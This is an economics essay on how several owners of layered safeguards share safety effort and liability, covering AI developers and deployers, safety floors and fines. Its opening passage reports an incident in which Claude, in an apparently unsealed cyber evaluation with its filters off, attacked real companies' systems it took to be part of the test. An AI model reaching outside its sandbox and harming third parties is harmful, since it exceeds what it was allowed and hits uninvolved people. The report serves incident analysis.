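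Within a single test, most of the safeguards were successive barriers. Claude could do harm only if the environment was open to the internet, nobody stopped the run and the target's own defences failed. If the environment had been perfectly sealed, live monitoring would have been unnecessary to prevent such harm, so the efforts of Irregular and Anthropic were substitutes. The models' usual filters were also a substitute for containment. Anthropic wrote that running models without them is safe only if the test is properly contained, and that the filters on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Anthropic said it left the filters off to measure what the model could do, so their absence is not evidence of free riding.

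The sentence in Claude's instructions saying it had no internet access worked differently from the other safeguards. It was harmless while the seal held, but once the seal was open, it led Claude to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thought Claude might have behaved differently if the instructions had said it did have access. The value of this instruction therefore depended on the seal, which makes the two complements.

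An open connection in any one of the tests could expose a stranger's website, so the tests were also separate paths to harm. A model that treats these paths as independent fits badly, because several developers used the same tester, and one mistaken assumption about how to connect a test could open many paths at once.

The companies published little about who was supposed to isolate the tests. When Anthropic described the misunderstanding with its partner in July, it did not say which of them was supposed to close the connection. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a practice of reviewing accidents without assigning blame. In a later assessment of four incidents, Anthropic wrote that all of them happened in evaluations built by the same partner. Irregular's own review attributed the incidents to "human oversight", according to Johnson (2026),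 in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It also argued that testers need to give models internet access to measure their hacking abilities fully.

None of this shows that incentives caused the incidents. If each firm had relaxed because it trusted the other, one would expect a misunderstanding about who closes a connection, but two firms that both cared a great deal could have the same misunderstanding, and so could two departments of one firm. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of the problem and promised more checks on its vendors. The owner of a successive barrier would do that on learning that the barrier in front was weaker than it had thought, but so would almost any firm after an accident. To show that free riding played a part, one would need to know how much each firm checked when it believed the other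 was checking, and how much it would have checked otherwise.

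## What changes when one owner moves first: AI developers and deployers

Cheng's guards choose how carefully to look without seeing how carefully their colleagues are looking, but many safeguards are put in place one after another. Irregular builds a test environment before a developer runs its model there, and an AI developer trains a model before a hospital or a travel agency builds a product on it. The later owner can look at the earlier work, and the first owner can predict how the later one will respond.

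### Leaning on the owner who comes later

In the earlier example, two owners' efforts add up, and the larger has $100 million at stake and the smaller $50 million. When they choose at the same time, the larger owner supplies the 4.6 units it wants. The smaller wants only 3.9 units in total, so it supplies none, and the risk is 1%.

If the larger owner goes first, the smaller owner will see what it has done and top up the total to 3.9 units. Any effort by the larger owner below that level only replaces work that the smaller one would have done anyway. The larger owner therefore has two sensible choices. It can supply 4.6 units itself, for a total cost of $5.6 million, or do nothing and accept a 2% risk, which costs it $2 million on average. It does nothing because that costs less.

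| Who goes first | Larger owner's effort | Smaller owner's effort | Chance of failure | Larger owner's total cost ($m) | Smaller owner's total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (same time) | 4.6 | 0 | 1% | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Smaller owner | 4.6 | 0 | 1% | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Larger owner | 0 | 3.9 | 2% | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Varian proves that under total effort, reliability is never higher when owners move in sequence than when they move at the same time. Going first is never a disadvantage, because only two outcomes are possible and the first mover picks the one it prefers. Someone who wants the safest system should therefore let the owner with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first.

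The larger owner could not have done this if both had chosen at once, because nobody would have believed its threat to do nothing. If the smaller owner had put in 3.9 units, the larger would have wanted to add another 0.7. Moving first makes the threat believable because the larger owner cannot add effort later. If it could, the smaller owner would leave the work to it, and the risk would return to 1%. An AI developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up most of its chances to add safeguards afterwards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still add filters, so its deployers have more reason to wait for it to act.

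For the larger owner to rely on the smaller one, the smaller must also have at least about $18 million at stake. Below that, as under best shot, the larger owner would do the work itself. Just above it, the larger owner relies on the smaller, and the system fails 5.6% of the time instead of 1%.

When two owners guard separate paths, the order in which they choose hardly matters. If each has $100 million at stake, the total risk is 2.01% when they choose at the same time and 2.00% when one goes first. Neither can make up for the other's weak link, so the first mover gains nothing by neglecting its own.

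### A weakest link in sequence

Under an exact weakest link, having owners choose in sequence prevents coordination failure. If one of two owners goes first, it knows that the other will see its effort and match it, up to the level the other would choose alone. The first mover therefore picks the highest level both will accept, which is 3.9 units for the larger and smaller owners above. Varian shows that this is the only equilibrium of the sequential game, and that it is the safest of the many that exist when owners choose at the same time. The result is the same whichever owner goes first.

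Moving in sequence doesn't solve the other problems of a weakest link. The risk is still 2%, although 1.3% would be better for the two owners together. Moving in sequence also doesn't help an owner who suspects that someone later in the chain is careless. If each of ten owners has a 90% chance of being careful, the first still stops at 3.7 units and the careful owners after it match that level, as they would if they had all chosen at the same time.

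### Using what the later owner sees

Holmström's theorem assumes that team members cannot see one another's effort. In *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, Strausz (1999) studied partners who work in turn and learn something about what earlier partners did, though they cannot prove it to a court. He found that a sharing rule with a balanced budget can then produce efficient effort. The rule uses limited penalties and, unlike Miller's scheme, does not require partners to report on one another.

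The running example illustrates how this is possible. Two owners share a single $100 million loss, their efforts add up, and somebody can measure the overall risk exactly. The best total effort is 4.6 units. The owners agree that if the risk is 1% or lower, each will pay half of the $1 million expected loss. If it is higher, the later owner will pay $3 million and the earlier owner will pay the rest.

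The later owner is willing to buy up to 2.5 units of effort to reach the target, because reaching it saves $2.5 million. The earlier owner therefore needs to supply 2.1 units. If it supplies slightly less, the later owner does nothing, the risk jumps to about 12%, and the expected loss rises to more than $12 million, of which the earlier owner pays over $9 million. So the earlier owner supplies the 2.1 units, and the later owner adds the rest.

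The payments always add up to the expected loss, so no outsider is needed. When both owners choose at once, a small cut by either causes the same small extra loss, which is too little to deter both of them. When one owner moves first, a small cut by that owner causes a large extra loss and a small cut by the later owner causes a small one, so the size of the loss shows who was responsible.

This example would fail if nobody could measure the risk precisely. Strausz reports that his own rule still works despite noise, sabotage, renegotiation and groups of partners acting together. A deployer that tests an AI model before using it has the kind of knowledge his result requires, since it learns something about the developer's work that it might struggle to prove. Whether firms write contracts that use this knowledge is a separate question.

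### A floor that makes the product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study firms with a much simpler contract, a fixed split of revenue. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a deployer adapts it for a particular use. In their simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to β₀ and the deployer raises it further to β₁. The final product earns revenue r for each unit of safety, and the developer keeps a share δ of it. The profits are

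developer: δ · r · β₁ − c₀ · β₀²

deployer: (1 − δ) · r · β₁ − c₁ · (β₁ − β₀)²

The squares mean that each further step in safety costs more than the one before. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, the final product, or both. If either firm refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. The deployer earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. Adding z costs z², so the marginal cost is 2z, and the deployer stops where 2z = 0.5, at z = 0.25, however much the developer has done. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

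Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 in the final product and sets no floor for the developer. The firms already exceed this level, but the requirement changes what would happen if the developer did nothing. The deployer would then have to add the full 0.49 or leave the market, instead of adding only 0.25.

The developer can therefore stop its safety work and lose only 0.005 in revenue. It saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises to 0.245. The deployer spends 0.2401 to earn 0.245, so it stays in the market with a profit of only 0.0049. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

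A weaker floor can do more damage. In this example, if the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50, the developer gains by stopping work, and safety drops to the floor. A floor of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter, while a floor of 0.37 would change nothing. If the developer received only 20% of the revenue, the harmful range would be 0.45 to 0.50. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some harmful floor exists whenever both firms receive part of the revenue.

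One version of the calculation lets the firms renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the 0.49 floor, to maximise their combined profit. The developer's share rises to about 88%. The deployer would then refuse to take part unless the developer did some of the work, so each adds 0.245 and safety is again 0.49. The developer earns 0.37 and the deployer earns nothing.

The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Laufer has since described it in Fast Company Middle East, using the example of a company that makes an application for clinical notes. A rule that covers only this company may lead it to do more safety work while the developer does less. In PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, he calls such a rule "a tool for the general provider to offload the safety burden." The developer might, for example, cut third-party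 safety audits.

### Floors that leave both firms better off

Even without a regulator, dividing the revenue leads both firms to do too little safety work. Each bears the whole cost of its work but keeps half of the resulting revenue, as in Holmström's teams, so each adds 0.25, although their combined profit is highest when each adds 0.5. Neither can rely on the other to add 0.5, because a deployer that receives a model with a safety level of 0.5 still gains most by adding 0.25.

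The table shows how different floors affect the two firms, assuming that they always split revenue equally.

| Floors | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on final product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on final product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
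| 0.5 on developer and 1 on final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both firms are better off than without rules only in the last row. The floors force each firm to do its part, so the other can safely do the same. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and suggest it might help explain why some firms openly ask for regulation. The model shows only that such a motive could exist. Firms may have other reasons to welcome rules, such as burdening their competitors.

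A strong floor on the final product alone also doubles safety, but the deployer pays most of the cost. The developer does just enough to keep the deployer from leaving, and takes nearly all the profit. A floor on the developer alone raises safety by less and has the opposite effect on profits.

Regulating both firms can still lower safety if the floors are too weak. With a floor of 0.05 on the developer and 0.45 on the final product, the developer does the minimum and safety falls to 0.45. Laufer and colleagues find that regulating only the developer never backfires. They also show that floors slightly above what both firms already do, such as 0.26 and 0.52 in this example, always raise both firms' profits.

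Developers also spend money on making their AI more useful, and a fuller version of the model lets both firms invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors on the deployer still backfire whenever the firms would otherwise invest in both, unless work on one makes work on the other much more expensive. In that case the firms may specialise. If regulation covers only the deployer, the developer can end up working on performance and leaving safety to the deployer.

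### Competing deployers and negotiated fees

The developer in this model can do nothing and still collect half of the revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes instead that the developer has to negotiate its fee after doing its safety work. One developer serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much data to buy for safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each deployer, each deployer buys its own safety data, and finally the deployers compete for customers.

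Only the deployers lose money when something goes wrong. A deployer that buys k units of data, after the developer has bought n, has an effective total of

k + (n + 1)^ρ

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The developer's data counts for less because it does not fit any one deployer's needs as closely. The added 1 stands for the safety that the model has before any extra training. As the total grows, accidents become rarer, but each further unit helps less than the last.

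Each deployer has a target for the combined effort, its own plus the developer's, and supplies whatever the developer has not. Varian derived this reaction function for the total-effort case. Deployers cut back when the developer does more, but the combined effort never falls.

Competition pushes this target above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers a deployer's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals. The deployer gains from this, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because the rivals lose those customers. If ten deployers sell products halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale, cutting costs is worth four times as much to one deployer as to the industry. If accident costs are also inversely proportional to the amount of data, each deployer's target is then twice the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

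That does not show that the products are too safe. When Tsoy also counts consumers' gains from the products, the ten deployers exceed the best level by only about 3%, and two deployers would fall about 13% short of it. These comparisons leave out harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for. An appendix adds this harm, and the best level then rises if further safety work can prevent most of the harm.

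The developer, by contrast, may invest too little. Better safety training saves every deployer money, and the developer can recover only part of that saving through its fees. Suppose ten deployers each have a target of 6 units, which they meet with their own data plus the square root of the amount of data the developer uses, and all data cost $1 a unit. If the developer can negotiate a flat fee worth half of each deployer's gain, it stops at 6.25 units, including the free starting unit, and each deployer has to buy 3.5 units. If the developer went on to 25 units, each deployer would have to buy only 1, and the whole chain would spend about $34 on data instead of $40.

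The products are equally safe in both cases, because the deployers make up the difference. The developer's underinvestment wastes money here but causes no additional accidents. With enough deployers, the developer can gain so much from its own work that it meets their whole target and the deployers buy nothing.

### Why only one of the models backfires

In Tsoy's model, a floor on the final product never reduces the developer's investment. A floor below the deployers' own target has no effect. If the floor is higher, the deployers buy enough data to reach it and the developer invests at least as much as before. A very strict floor could still make the AI too expensive for deployers to use, or drive the developer out of the market.

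Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their stylised quadratic costs and to their not directly modelling competition or bargaining. Bargaining alone can explain the difference. Suppose the earlier example, with squared costs and a single deployer, has a flat fee instead of a revenue split. The fee is agreed after the developer has finished its work and equals half of what the deployer would otherwise earn. The deployer now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 0.5. The developer still adds 0.25, so total safety is 0.75.

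If the regulator sets a floor of 0.74, the developer could again stop work and leave everything to the deployer. The deployer's extra spending on safety would then cut its earnings before the fee from 0.50 to 0.19, and the fee would fall from 0.25 to 0.10. The developer would save only 0.0625, so it keeps working. The same holds for every floor below 0.75. A developer that receives a share of profit bears part of the deployer's extra costs, unlike one that receives a share of revenue.

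Whether a weak safety floor backfires also depends on how the deployer reacts to the developer. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer does, until a floor forces it to make up for the developer's cuts. The regulator thus unintentionally lets the developer rely on the deployer. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up for those cuts even without a regulator, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to cut. The developer may therefore do less than its share even though the floor doesn't backfire.

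Competition seems less important for this result, since the flat-fee example has only one deployer. Competition mainly raises the deployers' target. Tsoy argues that adding developers would lower the fees but leave investment about the same, provided that deployers cannot easily switch between developers.

In both models, firms gain financially from safety, because Laufer and colleagues assume that a safer product earns more revenue and Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the deployer money. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer as firms train on more data. A deployer has much less reason to prevent a disaster whose losses would fall mostly on strangers or exceed everything the firm owns. Competition for customers might then lead it to spend less on safety rather than more.

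### What spending data could show

Laufer and colleagues turned to theory partly because they thought testing each kind of regulation empirically would be prohibitive. Some of the assumptions could still be tested without a new law. When a developer releases a version of its model with better safety training, deployers in Tsoy's model reduce their safety work by as much as the improvement allows, while those in Laufer and colleagues' model continue to add the same amount. Records of what deployers spent on testing, filters and further training before and after such a release would help show which prediction is more accurate.

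A rule that covered only deployers would be a more direct test, as long as it required no more safety than their products already had. In Laufer and colleagues' model, developers could spend less and deployers more, while in Tsoy's neither would change their spending. A stricter rule would be less informative, because deployers would spend more under both models.

Researchers would also need to know whether contracts tie a developer's income to deployers' revenue or use of the model on terms agreed in advance, or let deployers negotiate a lower fee after receiving a less safe model. A developer that charges everyone the same published price per unit of text is probably closer to Laufer and colleagues' assumption, since the price does not fall when one deployer has to spend more on safety.

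Spending figures alone would be hard to interpret. The same training can improve both safety and performance, and a firm that finds a cheaper method may spend less without doing worse. A developer also sells one model in many places, so a rule in a single state might affect too little of its income to change its behaviour. The most useful records would pair each firm's spending with safety tests of the model as the developer delivered it and of the product the deployer sold. If a rule led deployers to spend more while the delivered models did worse on the same tests and the final products did no better, that would be strong evidence that the rule had backfired.

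## Can penalties, liability or pay restore each owner's effort?

A safety floor sets an owner's minimum effort in advance. Fines, damages and bonuses change what the owner stands to gain or lose but leave the choice of effort to the owner. The right incentives depend on how the safeguards combine, so a fine that works well when layers back each other up can fail completely when safety depends on the weakest layer.

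### A fine on the owner whose effort is cheapest

Under total effort, the owner with the lowest cost of effort should do all the work, so only that owner needs a larger stake. Varian proposes fining that owner whenever the system fails, by an amount equal to everyone else's loss from the failure.

In an earlier example, one owner had $300 million at stake and a cost of $2 million per unit of effort. It did all the work and left a risk of 0.67%, although a second owner, with $100 million at stake, could supply effort for $1 million per unit. A $300 million fine raises the second owner's stake to $400 million, so it supplies 6 units and cuts the risk to 0.25%. The first owner wants only 5 units in total, so it stops working. The fine corrects both the amount of effort and who supplies it, and the combined cost of effort and expected losses falls from $12.7 million to $7 million.

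In Varian's notation, the cheaper owner now maximises

v₁ · P(x₁ + x₂) − v₂ · [1 − P(x₁ + x₂)] − c₁x₁

and stops where (v₁ + v₂) · P′ = c₁, which is the condition for the social optimum. Varian's paper prints a plus sign before the fine, which would make it a reward for failure. This is only a slip, since the condition he states next follows from a minus sign.

Varian also considers strict liability, under which the cheaper owner pays the other owner instead of the state. The other owner then receives the same value whether the system works or fails, so it makes no effort. This does no harm here, because that owner should make none anyway. But if the payment exceeded the loss, the other owner might want an accident to happen. Varian expects that real failures would attract many plaintiffs, each seeking as much compensation as possible.

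The fine raises the cheaper owner's total cost from $0.7 million to $7 million, and somebody has to know whose effort is cheapest. Putting the whole burden on one owner is also wrong when several should work. Varian cites the legal economist Steven Shavell's point that making the "least-cost avoider" liable is correct only in rather special circumstances. It is correct for total effort with constant costs, but not for Cheng's guards, who have rising costs.

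### A standard of care for a weakest link

Strict liability does not restore each owner's effort under a weakest link. If one owner must compensate the other in full, the compensated owner loses nothing in an accident and makes no effort. The system is then certain to fail, however hard the liable owner works.

Varian therefore turns to negligence. A court sets a level of due care, and an owner who falls short of it pays the other's losses if the system fails, while an owner who meets it owes nothing. In the running example, with stakes of $100 million and $50 million, the optimum is 4.3 units each, but the owner with less at stake stops at 3.9. If a court sets the standard at 4.3 and this owner stays at 3.9, it bears both losses if the system fails, and its effort and expected losses total $6.9 million. Meeting the standard lowers that total to $5 million, so the owner raises its effort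 to 4.3.

Varian notes that many worse equilibria remain and that the standard helps by serving as a focal point. Compensation can also rule out a worse equilibrium. Suppose two identical owners, each with $100 million at stake, both put in 2 units when the standard is 4.6. Each expects to bear $15.5 million in effort and losses. If one of them moves up to the standard alone, it bears only the $4.6 million it spends on effort, because the careless owner must compensate it for its losses. The two therefore do not stay at 2 units.

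Both owners may stay at 2 units each if the careful owner cannot collect any payment. Suppose the state keeps any payment and courts apply the but-for test, which holds an owner liable only for harm that would not have occurred without its own lapse. At 2 units each, either owner can truthfully argue that the other's weak safeguard would have let the accident happen anyway, so neither pays. An owner who moved up to the standard alone would raise its total cost from $15.5 million to $18.1 million. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* discusses such cases, where either lapse alone would have caused the full harm, among those where the but-for test can give counterintuitive results.

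A negligence rule can also produce the best effort when safety depends on total effort, and Varian says that the argument extends to any other way of combining efforts. The rule requires much more information than a fine, because a court must know what each owner did and what it should have done. Courts may also check only some of the ways an owner could reduce harm. Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, give the example of a factory that causes 150 units of harm. Precautions costing 15 would remove 30 units, and producing less, at a cost of 10 in lost profit, would remove another 20. Both are worthwhile, but a court that checks only the precautions leaves the factory with no reason to produce less, so the harm stays at 120 instead of falling to 100. An AI deployer could similarly test each use of a model carefully and still put it to too many uses.

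### Making every owner pay the whole loss

Sometimes nobody can observe individual efforts, but somebody can measure their combined result. Rain washes fertiliser and pesticides from many farms into one river, and an inspector can measure the pollution without knowing which farm it came from. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, which she published in a journal three years later, proposed charging every farm for the pollution of the whole group. If x is the measured pollution and x̄ the target, farm *i* pays

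tᵢ · (x − x̄) + kᵢ when pollution exceeds the target

tᵢ · (x − x̄) when it does not

The farm pays tᵢ for each unit of pollution above the target and receives tᵢ for each unit below it, while kᵢ is a fixed penalty for missing the target. Either tᵢ or kᵢ alone can produce the best effort. If each unit of pollution does the same damage, the simplest version sets kᵢ to zero and tᵢ to the damage from one unit. Each farm then bears the full damage of its own last unit, because the other farms' payments do not reduce its own.

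Segerson points out that a regulator can break the budget more easily than a firm can, since nothing requires the payments to add up to the damage. Karp, an agricultural economist, describes Segerson's proposal as an "ambient tax" that draws on Holmström's analysis of teams. Farms can choose the cheapest way to reduce pollution, and the regulator does not have to inspect them, though it must know their costs and how each farm's work affects the river. A farm may also owe money because of the weather.

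The payments for clean water are a weakness because every farm receives credit for the whole reduction, so five farms would together receive five times its value. Cooter and Porat object that the farms would gain by colluding to cut pollution far below the sensible level. Their rule keeps the charge but drops the reward, making each party liable for all the harm above the target, no matter who caused it.

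In one example, two factories each emit 150 units of pollution and three each emit 100, for a total of 600. The regulator sets a target of 500. If nothing changes, each factory owes damages for the whole 100 units of excess. A factory that can remove 50 units at a cost of 25 would save 50 in damages by doing so. If the five divided the damages equally, the same work would save it only 10, so it would not do the work. When all the factories respond to the full charge, pollution falls to the target and nobody pays damages.

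The target also keeps firms from paying too much. If each of five factories had to pay for all the remaining 500 units, each would pay five times the harm it caused, and some might close. Factories that meet the target pay nothing for the harm they still do, so slightly too many firms may enter the industry. Cooter and Porat would correct this with an entry tax.

A regulator that does not know the best target can start with a lenient one and tighten it each year until firms begin to miss it. If the target is too strict, each firm acting alone still does the right amount, but the firms have a strong reason to collude. In one example, five polluters emit the optimal total of 500 against a mistaken target of 400, so each pays 100. Together they could avoid all 500 in payments by cutting another 100 units.

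This rule fits safety failures less neatly than pollution. Suppose five owners have backup layers and a failure would cost strangers $100 million. If the optimal risk of failure is 1%, the optimal expected harm is $1 million, but the actual harm in any year is either zero or $100 million. After an accident, each owner would owe $99 million, or $495 million in total, even if all five had been as careful as they should have been. The incentive is almost exactly right, but unlike careful factories, careful owners may still have to pay.

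The table shows how three ways of assigning that $100 million affect the risk, assuming that owners can pay and do not collude.

| How the safeguards combine | Five equal shares | Whole loss on one owner | Whole loss on each owner | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Separate paths | 28.8% | 100% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Exact weakest link | 5% at best | 100% | 1% at best | 5% |

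Making one owner pay works only when that owner's effort can replace the others'. On separate paths or under a weakest link, the owners who pay nothing neglect their safeguards. Making every owner pay the whole loss works for backup layers and separate paths, but it causes too much effort under an exact weakest link. There, each further unit of safety requires effort from all five owners, and the best equilibrium reduces the risk to 1% when 5% would be cheaper overall. The five spend $8 million more on effort to avoid $4 million of expected losses. Splitting the loss equally works better in that case, provided that the owners are alike and settle on the best equilibrium.

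### The outsider who profits from failure

When every owner pays the whole loss, someone outside the group receives more than the accident cost. In the earlier scheme that adds an $80 million penalty to each of five owners' shares, the outsider gains $400 million when the system fails.

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this gives the outsider a moral hazard problem of its own. Suppose the outsider secretly pays one owner to drop a unit of effort. This raises the risk of an accident from 1% to 2.7% and the outsider's expected income by $6.9 million. The owner saves $1 million on effort, but its expected losses rise by $1.7 million, so a bribe of $1 million would be enough. Rewarding success has the same problem, because an outsider who promised each owner $80 million for every year without an accident would save $400 million in a year with one.

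Eswaran and Kotwal use this to explain why such schemes are rarer than direct supervision, even though they would save the cost of supervising. Rasmusen adds that the outsider's greed also helps, because it makes the threat believable. After a bad result, every team member would like to tear up the contract and share whatever is left, but the outsider will refuse.

A government that collects fines is less likely than a private firm to bribe anyone, though an agency that depended on fines for its budget would have a mild form of the same incentive. If the money goes to victims instead, they may become less careful. Cooter and Porat note that compensated victims may do less to protect themselves than victims who bear their own losses. For example, a company that could recover every loss from a break-in would have less reason to replace its weak passwords.

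### Owners who cannot pay

An owner cannot lose more than it has. In the running example, if a failure would do $10 billion of damage and the owner is worth $100 million, it makes half the effort it should and reduces the risk only to 1%, while the social optimum is 0.01%. A larger fine would not help, because the owner could not pay it. Likewise, five owners worth $20 million each make no more effort when each is liable for a full $100 million loss than when they split it equally, because each can lose only $20 million either way.

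The effect of one poor owner depends on the combination rule. Suppose each of five owners is liable for the full $100 million loss, but one has only $20 million. With backup layers, the other four can do the work and the risk stays at 1%. Under a weakest link, the poor owner stops reducing risk at 5%, and so does everyone else. On separate paths, the poor owner neglects its own path and the total risk rises from 5% to about 9%. Cooter and Porat add that if one party is certain to fall short, the others may owe damages for harm they could not prevent. They suggest raising the target in such cases, as a regulator might after a natural disaster.

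One remedy is to penalise smaller and more frequent events. If near misses are 50 times as likely as accidents and fall in the same proportion when owners take more care, a fine of $2 million for each near miss has the same effect on effort as a fine of $100 million for each accident, and many more firms could pay it. But the smaller fine also gives firms a reason to hide near misses, and the remedy fails if the events that lead to a catastrophe differ from the ordinary near misses that inspectors can count. Another remedy is to make owners buy insurance or post a bond before they start work, although a small firm may be unable to afford a bond large enough for a catastrophe.

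### Owners who fear large losses

Holmström's group penalty produces the best effort when members care only about their average income. Rasmusen found that it does not generally do so when they dislike risk. His "massacre", which punishes all but one randomly chosen member after a bad result, outdoes other balanced contracts because it is the riskiest lottery a team can set up, with the highest possible probability of losing everything and a small chance of a very large gain.

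Members also have to expect that the lottery will take place, but beforehand they would all prefer to cancel it and share the money. Rasmusen suggests drawing the unlucky member before anyone sees the team's result, or using a published random number such as a stock price. Once members know who has lost, the winners will block any change.

This fear can cost the owners more than it saves them. Suppose that five owners with backup layers divide a $100 million loss equally. Each has $20 million at stake, and they leave a risk of 5%. If they instead draw lots to decide who pays, each has a one in five chance of paying the whole $100 million. An owner who cares only about average losses would see no difference. Now suppose that losing $100 million is 25 times as bad for an owner as losing $20 million, because it would ruin the firm. Each owner then acts as if it had $100 million at stake, and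 the risk falls to the optimal 1%. But an accident can still happen, and the fear of ruin is as bad for the owners as another $4 million of expected losses. Their total cost is $9.6 million, compared with $8 million when they divide the loss equally, so the lottery leaves them worse off even though it makes the system safer.

### Paying for success when every task must succeed

An organisation that depends on several safeguard owners can also pay them a bonus when nothing goes wrong. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) studies a principal, such as a firm that hires contractors, who sees only whether a project succeeded. The principal decides which agents to motivate and how much to offer each one, and both choices depend on whether the project needs every agent's task to succeed or only one.

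Suppose a firm hires two testers, each responsible for one task. A careful check costs a tester $2 million and raises their task's chance of success from 50% to 90%. The project succeeds only if both tasks do, so its chance of success is 81% when both testers check, 45% when one does and 25% when neither does. If the other tester checks, a tester's own check raises the project's chance of success by 36 percentage points, so a bonus of $5.6 million, paid if the project succeeds, is enough to make checking worthwhile. If the other tester does not check, the increase is only 20 points, and the bonus would have to be $10 million.

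If the firm promises each tester $5.6 million, both checking is an equilibrium, but so is neither checking. The firm can rule out the second outcome by promising one tester slightly more than $10 million, because that tester will then check whatever the other does. The other tester knows this, so it will check for slightly more than $5.6 million. If the firm divided the same total equally, each tester would get about $7.8 million, and both might still skip the check.

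Identical testers receive unequal pay because each needs a different kind of assurance. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) cites Eyal Winter's 2004 work for the idea that treating identical agents differently can help them coordinate. The testers may think the unequal pay is unfair, and the model leaves out any effect this has on their work.

### Paying for success when one task is enough

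Now suppose that each tester backs up the other, so the project succeeds if either task does. The chance of success is 75% if neither tester checks, 95% if one does and 99% if both do. A tester who checks alone still needs a $10 million bonus. For both to check, each needs $50 million, because the second check adds only 4 percentage points. If success is worth $100 million to the firm, it will pay only one tester to check, even though a second check would cost $2 million and add $4 million of expected value.

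| | Both tasks must succeed | One task is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Testers the firm pays to check | 2 | 1 |
| Expected bonuses | $9.0m | $9.5m |
| Firm's expected gain after bonuses | $72m | $85.5m |
| Gain if the firm could see who checked | $77m | $95m |

If the firm could see who had checked, it would pay each tester $2 million for doing so. This monitoring would be worth $9.5 million to the firm when the tasks back each other up and $5 million when both must succeed, though different numbers could reverse the order. *Combinatorial agency* finds that the benefit of monitoring depends crucially on whether the agents' actions are substitutes or complements. In this example, monitoring backup testers raises the project's total value by only $2 million, and the rest of the firm's gain comes out of the testers' bonuses.

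### Naming one responsible member

These bonuses depend on the firm withholding them after a failure. Li and Schnedler study a manager who hesitates to do so because she does not want to punish someone who was not at fault.

In their model, a project needs work from at least two people. Members get the chance, one after another in random order, to take charge and ask the others for help. If one declines, the chance passes to the next, so only the last member's refusal makes failure certain. The manager sees the failure but does not know who was last. Suppose that five members each expect a bonus of $10,000, and that wrongly withholding one would trouble the manager as much as losing $25,000. Each member has at most a one in five chance of being responsible, so withholding that member's bonus saves $10,000 but brings an expected loss equivalent to at least $20,000. The manager therefore pays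 everyone. The members foresee this, and none of them takes charge.

Naming one member as responsible solves the problem if the manager has no power to punish the others. Only the named member can lose a bonus, so only he has a reason to take charge. If he declines, the manager knows whose fault the failure was and can withhold his bonus without qualms. If she could punish anyone, naming him would have no effect and responsibility would become diffuse again. The named member must also be able to get help from the others, who in the model feel uncomfortable refusing a colleague who has already put in work. He has to share the reward with everyone whose help is essential.

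This differs from Holmström's group penalty, under which a manager punishes everyone regardless of fault. Li and Schnedler's argument applies better to managers who value fairness or morale than to courts. Naming a person is also less useful when different firms own the separate paths, because an employee of one firm may have no influence over the others.

### Liability and duties for AI firms

Several AI firms may contribute to the same accident, for example a developer, a company that builds a product on its model and a supplier of other software. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If two or more firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable.

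*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that this form of liability makes each defendant liable for the entire harm, but the plaintiff cannot recover more than that harm in total. This limit makes the rule very different from Cooter and Porat's. A firm that has paid the victim may be able to recover part of the payment from the others, and the firms' final shares add up to the loss. If five solvent firms expect equal final shares, each has only a fifth of the loss at stake.

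Joint and several liability mainly protects the victim if one of the firms cannot pay. A rich developer whose partners are nearly bankrupt may have to bear the whole loss. This gives the developer the right incentive when the layers back each other up, but it does little to make the partners careful when the layers guard separate paths. The directive also lets a manufacturer that includes a small company's software in its product waive by contract its right to recover damages from that company. This resembles BP's promises to its contractors and can leave the small company with almost nothing at stake. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a business whose systems an AI model broke into would have to rely on other law.

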